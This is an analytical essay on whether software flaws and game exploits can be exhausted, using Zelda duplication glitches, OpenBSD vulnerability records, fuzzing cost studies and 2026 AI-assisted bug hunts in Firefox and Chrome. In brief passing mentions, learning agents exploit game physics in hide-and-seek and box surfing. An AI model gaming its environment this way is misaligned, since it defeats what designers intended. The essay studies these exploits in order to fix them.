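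A speed limit like the one considered earlier for thin walls is a small example. If the engine caps every object's speed at 9 metres per second just before moving it, and the time step is 0.01 seconds, then no point on the object can travel more than 0.09 metres in one step, so the object can't skip a wall 0.1 metres thick. This is true for every policy and training budget, provided that the wall stands still and nothing else in the engine moves the object. A solver that separates overlapping shapes by shifting them directly could still push the object out on the far side. The speed limit also doesn't prevent an agent from walking around the end of the wall.

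To prove something about the engine as a whole, developers would need an exact description of its code, including collisions and round-off, and an exact statement of what must never happen. For the parcel yard, they could try to prove that no parcel reaches the depot except through the gate. Even if they succeeded, the robot could still carry one parcel back and forth across the depot's line, because the property doesn't rule out repeated deliveries. Strong convergence would require a property that covers everything the designers did not intend, including exploits nobody has thought of yet.

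A proof about a design may also not cover the program that implements it. Böhme cites a theft of $31 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in July 2017. Researchers had formally verified that the underlying protocol was sound, but the thief exploited a flaw in its implementation.

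## What long patching records and stronger searchers show

The NHL search ended after 30 runs, too few to tell whether the goalkeeper's weaknesses were running out. Longer series for game engines are hard to find, but players and security researchers have spent years searching some programs for flaws, and much of what they found is public.

### Duplicating items in Tears of the Kingdom

Nintendo released The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom, an adventure game full of physics puzzles, in May 2023. Players soon found several ways to copy valuable items. In the best-known method, according to Digital Trends' *Zelda*, they attached a material to an arrow and then dropped two identical bows in quick succession. Presumably the game gave the material back to the player while leaving a copy on a dropped bow.

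| Version | Date | Item duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 12 May | Several methods work |
| 1.1.1 | 19 May | The methods still work, perhaps with tighter timing |
| 1.1.2 | 25 May | The known methods stop working |
| 1.1.2, later | Soon after the update | Players report a new method |

SVG's *Zelda* reports that some players found the timing tighter after the first update, 1.1.1, while Curtis (2023), in *Nintendo Removes Many Tears of the Kingdom Item Duplication Glitches*, thought that update had left the glitches alone. If the timing did change, the update made the exploit harder to perform without removing it, as the stricter penalties did in hide-and-seek.

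Nintendo's official notes for version 1.1.2, reprinted in Shacknews' *The Legend of Zelda* (2023), don't mention duplication, so anyone counting exploits from them would have missed the episode. Players worked out what had changed by trying their old methods. GamesRadar's *Tears of the Kingdom patch removes every known variant* reported a complete success, but GameLuster (2023) cautioned that nobody had confirmed this, because players were finding more duplication glitches every day.

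The update stopped the trick with the bows and, as Dot Esports noted, at least one variant that used other steps. Nintendo may have repaired one fault behind both or fixed each separately. A glitch that let players take an unbreakable sword out of the game's opening is probably a separate fault, since it moves an item rather than copying one.

The method that EssentiallySports reported as working after 1.1.2 is harder to classify. Some players had turned off automatic updates to keep the older version, and they could have tried the new method there to see whether the update had introduced it. Even then, only someone with the source code could say whether a single repair would have stopped both the new method and the old ones.

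### A game that stays the same

If a game never changes, an exploit found long after release can't be the result of a patch. The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time came out on cartridge in 1998. Nintendo fixed some bugs in later printings, but first-printing cartridges still run the original code.

In 2019, 21 years after the game's release, players found one of its most powerful glitches. They made the game unload an object that the hero was still carrying. The game kept updating the object's position and angle, overwriting memory it had since reused for something else. By controlling those values, players could eventually run their own code and jump to the ending.

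Over those 21 years, players gained emulators, which let them pause the game, return to a saved moment and watch its memory. The game had the same exploits as in 1998, but these tools helped players find more of them. So Nintendo's patch didn't necessarily cause the new duplication method in Tears of the Kingdom.

Neither game has a record of how many hours players spent searching, so we can't calculate a discovery rate for either. Security research also lacks data on search time, but its records cover far more flaws.

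### Seven and a half years of OpenBSD

Rescorla's data in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) did not rule out a constant rate of discovery for flaws in a given piece of software over long periods. If the rate is constant, years of patching have barely reduced the supply of flaws.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They followed the system from version 2.3, released in May 1998, through fourteen later versions, until November 2005. They merged five lists of reported vulnerabilities and read old source code by hand to find the version in which each flaw first appeared.

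This last step was laborious but essential, because new code adds flaws that can hide a decline in the number found in older code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 had been there since version 2.3. Researchers reported 58 of these in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. (This comparison omits one of the 87.) The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap, so the decline is probably real.

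It was slow, though. Half of the known old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and the true median is longer if many are still undiscovered. When Ozment and Schechter divided the study into eight periods instead of two, the counts were so noisy that a straight line would have fitted them as well as a curve. A separate test for a trend became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. A studio with a few months of data on its own exploits probably won't see as clear a trend.

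Ozment and Schechter also tried seven models in which the discovery rate declines over time. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed their checks. Under that model, the rate fell from 0.051 flaws found per day at the start to 0.024 at the end. They used it to estimate that researchers had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would imply a total of about 129, with 42 not yet found.

The percentage is hard to reconcile with the curve, which has no upper limit. Based on the two rates, the curve predicts about 53 more finds over the next seven and a half years and passes the estimated total in less than six years. The falling rate is much better supported than the estimate of what remained.

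The rate could also have fallen because fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter say that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More flaws may bring in more people, or more people may fix more flaws, and either would make a count of fixes a poor measure of how many flaws remain.

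In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, up to 2020. They concluded that both programs grow more secure with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. Developers can keep adding flaws in new code while the old code improves for decades.

### What the next bug costs

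Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, could measure search effort because their searchers were machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. Both fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it.

The researchers estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the recorded times, assuming that twice as many machines would make the same run go twice as fast. The assumption is generous, since real machines lose some time coordinating.

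Extra machines found the same bugs much sooner, but they were poor at finding additional ones. With 512 times the computing power, a search that had taken 5 hours and 40 minutes took less than a minute. Böhme and Falk write that each additional bug found within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines. At that rate, ten more bugs would need about a thousand times as many machines, and twenty more would need about a million times as many.

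As with large operating systems, the likely reason is that the programs have bugs at every level of difficulty, and bugs that are ten times rarer take ten times as many inputs to find. The number of bugs found then follows the same logarithmic pattern as Musa's curve, but here searchers losing interest can't explain the slowdown.

This is fairly good news for a developer whose opponents use the same tool. In Böhme and Falk's example, Google's fuzzers no longer find new bugs on 25,000 machines, but running them on 2.5 million machines for a month finds five critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find another five, and even then might find fewer.

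The pattern isn't perfectly regular. Coverage of one program, libxml2, rose unexpectedly toward the end of the run. The researchers let the fuzzer continue for three months and found two phases, each close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale but with different slopes. Extending the first line would have underestimated later coverage. Learning agents can be even less regular. In hide-and-seek, agents trained with small batches never reached the later stages.

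### Bringing in a different searcher

The exponential growth in effort applies to one fuzzer used in one way. Google (2024) had language models write new fuzz targets, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a particular part of the code. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The new targets revealed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. Google believes the existing targets couldn't have reached it. If so, running them on more machines wouldn't have found it.

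Reading code can also make a model more likely to find a flaw that it would otherwise have a tiny but nonzero chance of finding. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw in how Firefox handles web page tables. Triggering it requires a special setting and more than 65,535 rows, enough to overflow a 16-bit number. Fuzzers had missed it for years because they would rarely build such a table by chance, but someone who sees the 16-bit field in the code knows how many rows to try.

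The supply of security bugs at Mozilla seemed to grow abruptly in early 2026, according to monthly counts that Willison (2026) transcribed from Mozilla's chart. Mozilla fixed 17 to 31 security bugs a month in 2025, 258 in all. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Of the April bugs, 271 came from one evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old.

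The steady counts of 2025 reflected what the existing searchers could find each month and gave almost no indication of how many flaws the browser contained.

### A fuzzer and a language model in Chrome

A language model doesn't simply find everything a fuzzer finds and more. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. BigSleep prompts a language model once a day to review new code and write a test case for any bug it notices. Which tool came out ahead from April to September 2026 depends on what one counts:

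| Count | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities with a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The last row gives the fairest comparison because it leaves out repeated reports and intended behaviour. Groß puts the overlap between the two tools at 25% of the specific bugs reported. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, he estimated the overlap at roughly 60%.

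Biologists use overlap of this kind to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. For two bug-finding tools, this capture-recapture estimate is

total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both.

The answer depends on what the 25% is a percentage of. Suppose it means the share of all distinct flaws that both tools found. If *b* is the number found by both, then

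*b* / (45 + 37 − *b*) = 0.25,

which gives *b* = 16.4 and a total of 45 × 37 / 16.4, or about 102. The table also shows what happens if the percentage refers to the fuzzer's 37 finds, and what a 60% overlap would imply for the same counts:

| Overlap as a share of | Overlap | Found by both | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct finds | 25% | 16 | 102 | 36 |
| All distinct finds | 60% | 31 | 54 | 3 |
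| Fuzzilli's finds | 25% | 9 | 180 | 107 |
| Fuzzilli's finds | 60% | 22 | 75 | 15 |

The number of flaws that both tools missed could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 107. Groß warns that the lower overlap is probably an underestimate. In daily use, once one tool has reported a flaw and a developer has fixed it, the other tool can no longer find it. A fix can also make a duplicate report disappear from the tracker before anyone links it to the original. The experiments were designed to test which flaws each tool can find, so their overlap should be closer to the one the formula needs. But they covered a different set of flaws, so the 60% rows are only an illustration.

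The formula also assumes that the tools work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 that neither tool can find. If each tool finds 40 of the easy ones at random, they will share about 32, and the estimate will be 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which misses the 50 hard flaws. If the tools specialise in different kinds of flaw, they will share fewer finds and the estimate will be too high. Since both tools concentrate on newly added code, none of these totals covers V8 as a whole.

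A game studio could get cleaner numbers by running two searchers on copies of one frozen build and fixing nothing until both had finished.

### Will the flaws run out?

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's developers conclude from the many bugs found in their software that "the defects are finite" and that it is becoming possible to find them all. They argue that attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months of expert effort looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed, while defenders had to find every flaw. That advantage shrinks if a model can find anything an expert can.

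Mozilla reports that Claude Mythos Preview can find every category of vulnerability that humans can, but that it found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla's developers disagree with some commentators' prediction that future models will discover kinds of flaw that people can't understand. They argue that engineers build a browser from modules so that humans can reason about it.

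The second observation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The list includes only flaws that the model could find and the engineers could understand well enough to confirm, so any flaws beyond their abilities would be missing even if they existed.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, a theoretical paper from 2023, considers whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense, as fractions are, with always another between any two. A frozen program has a finite number of lines, which suggests that it needs only a finite number of repairs. Even then, Böhme and Falk's results show that a searcher that stays the same can use up any budget before it finds every vulnerability.

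Browsers aren't frozen either. Suppose that new code adds 20 flaws a month and that searching removes a tenth of the current stock each month. The stock settles where the two balance:

20 / 0.1 = 200 flaws.

A searcher that removes half of the stock each month greatly reduces this, but only to 40. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 reported flaws entered the code after the study began. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code and people stop understanding it, bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve.

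Events since April don't settle the dispute. In May, Mozilla wrote that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs but was pleased with the trend. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is far fewer than 271, which could mean that fewer bugs remain, that the search was shorter, or that the model had different strengths. Nobody has published how much effort went into finding either set.

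Counts of fixes per release are also hard to interpret. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with finding 167 flaws fixed in a single October release, about twice OpenAI's own figure. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug its staff find, instead of grouping them. Mozilla also moved to a faster release cycle in September. The number of advisories can therefore rise and the number of fixes per release fall even if the rate of discovery stays the same.

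The workload is still growing. Firefox's developers now spend 27% of their engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic and thinks AI lets his engineers fix flaws before criminals can use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the surge in discoveries could cause more outages if companies handle it badly. Hurried patches could be one cause, given how often ordinary fixes fail.

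Mozilla's most encouraging evidence is that the models in the 2026 search repeatedly tried a line of attack that had worked before, and failed. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their behaviour from shared templates called prototypes, so an attacker who alters a prototype can affect every object based on it. Researchers had used this several times to escape the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the browser. Mozilla's developers froze the prototypes by default, so that code can't alter them, rather than patching each route separately. They later saw the models' failed attempts in the search logs.

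This is close to the test that game engines lack. Developers fixed a cause instead of its symptoms, and a much stronger searcher then attacked the same spot. The searcher's failure is much stronger evidence that the fix works than a clean replay would be, though it doesn't prove that no bypass exists.

### How far this carries over to games

When fuzzers and models search a browser for flaws, they often get a reliable signal that they have found one. Mozilla rates many flaws as serious because a memory checker reports an error, without waiting for anyone to build a working attack. A bug that gives a player a second diamond doesn't crash the game, so it doesn't produce that kind of signal.

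Item duplication is closer to a logic bug, in which a program breaks the implicit rules it is supposed to follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. Models can evidently make some progress without a crash to guide them, but the hundreds of memory errors in Firefox are a poor basis for predicting how quickly they would find physics exploits.

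Developers can sometimes supply the missing signal. For diamonds, the game could check after every action that

diamonds now = diamonds before + collected − spent.

Any duplication method would break this rule, whether it used bows or menus, as long as the game correctly records how many diamonds are collected and spent. It's much harder to write a rule that separates box surfing from walking.

Games also contain plenty of ordinary software, to which the evidence from browsers applies more directly. In July 2026 Glenn Fiedler, a veteran network programmer and until then a firm sceptic of AI, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over his own open-source networking libraries, which many games use. *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the model found serious security flaws in ten-year-old code that Fiedler had thought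 completely secure. After fixing the libraries, he urged other game programmers to check theirs.
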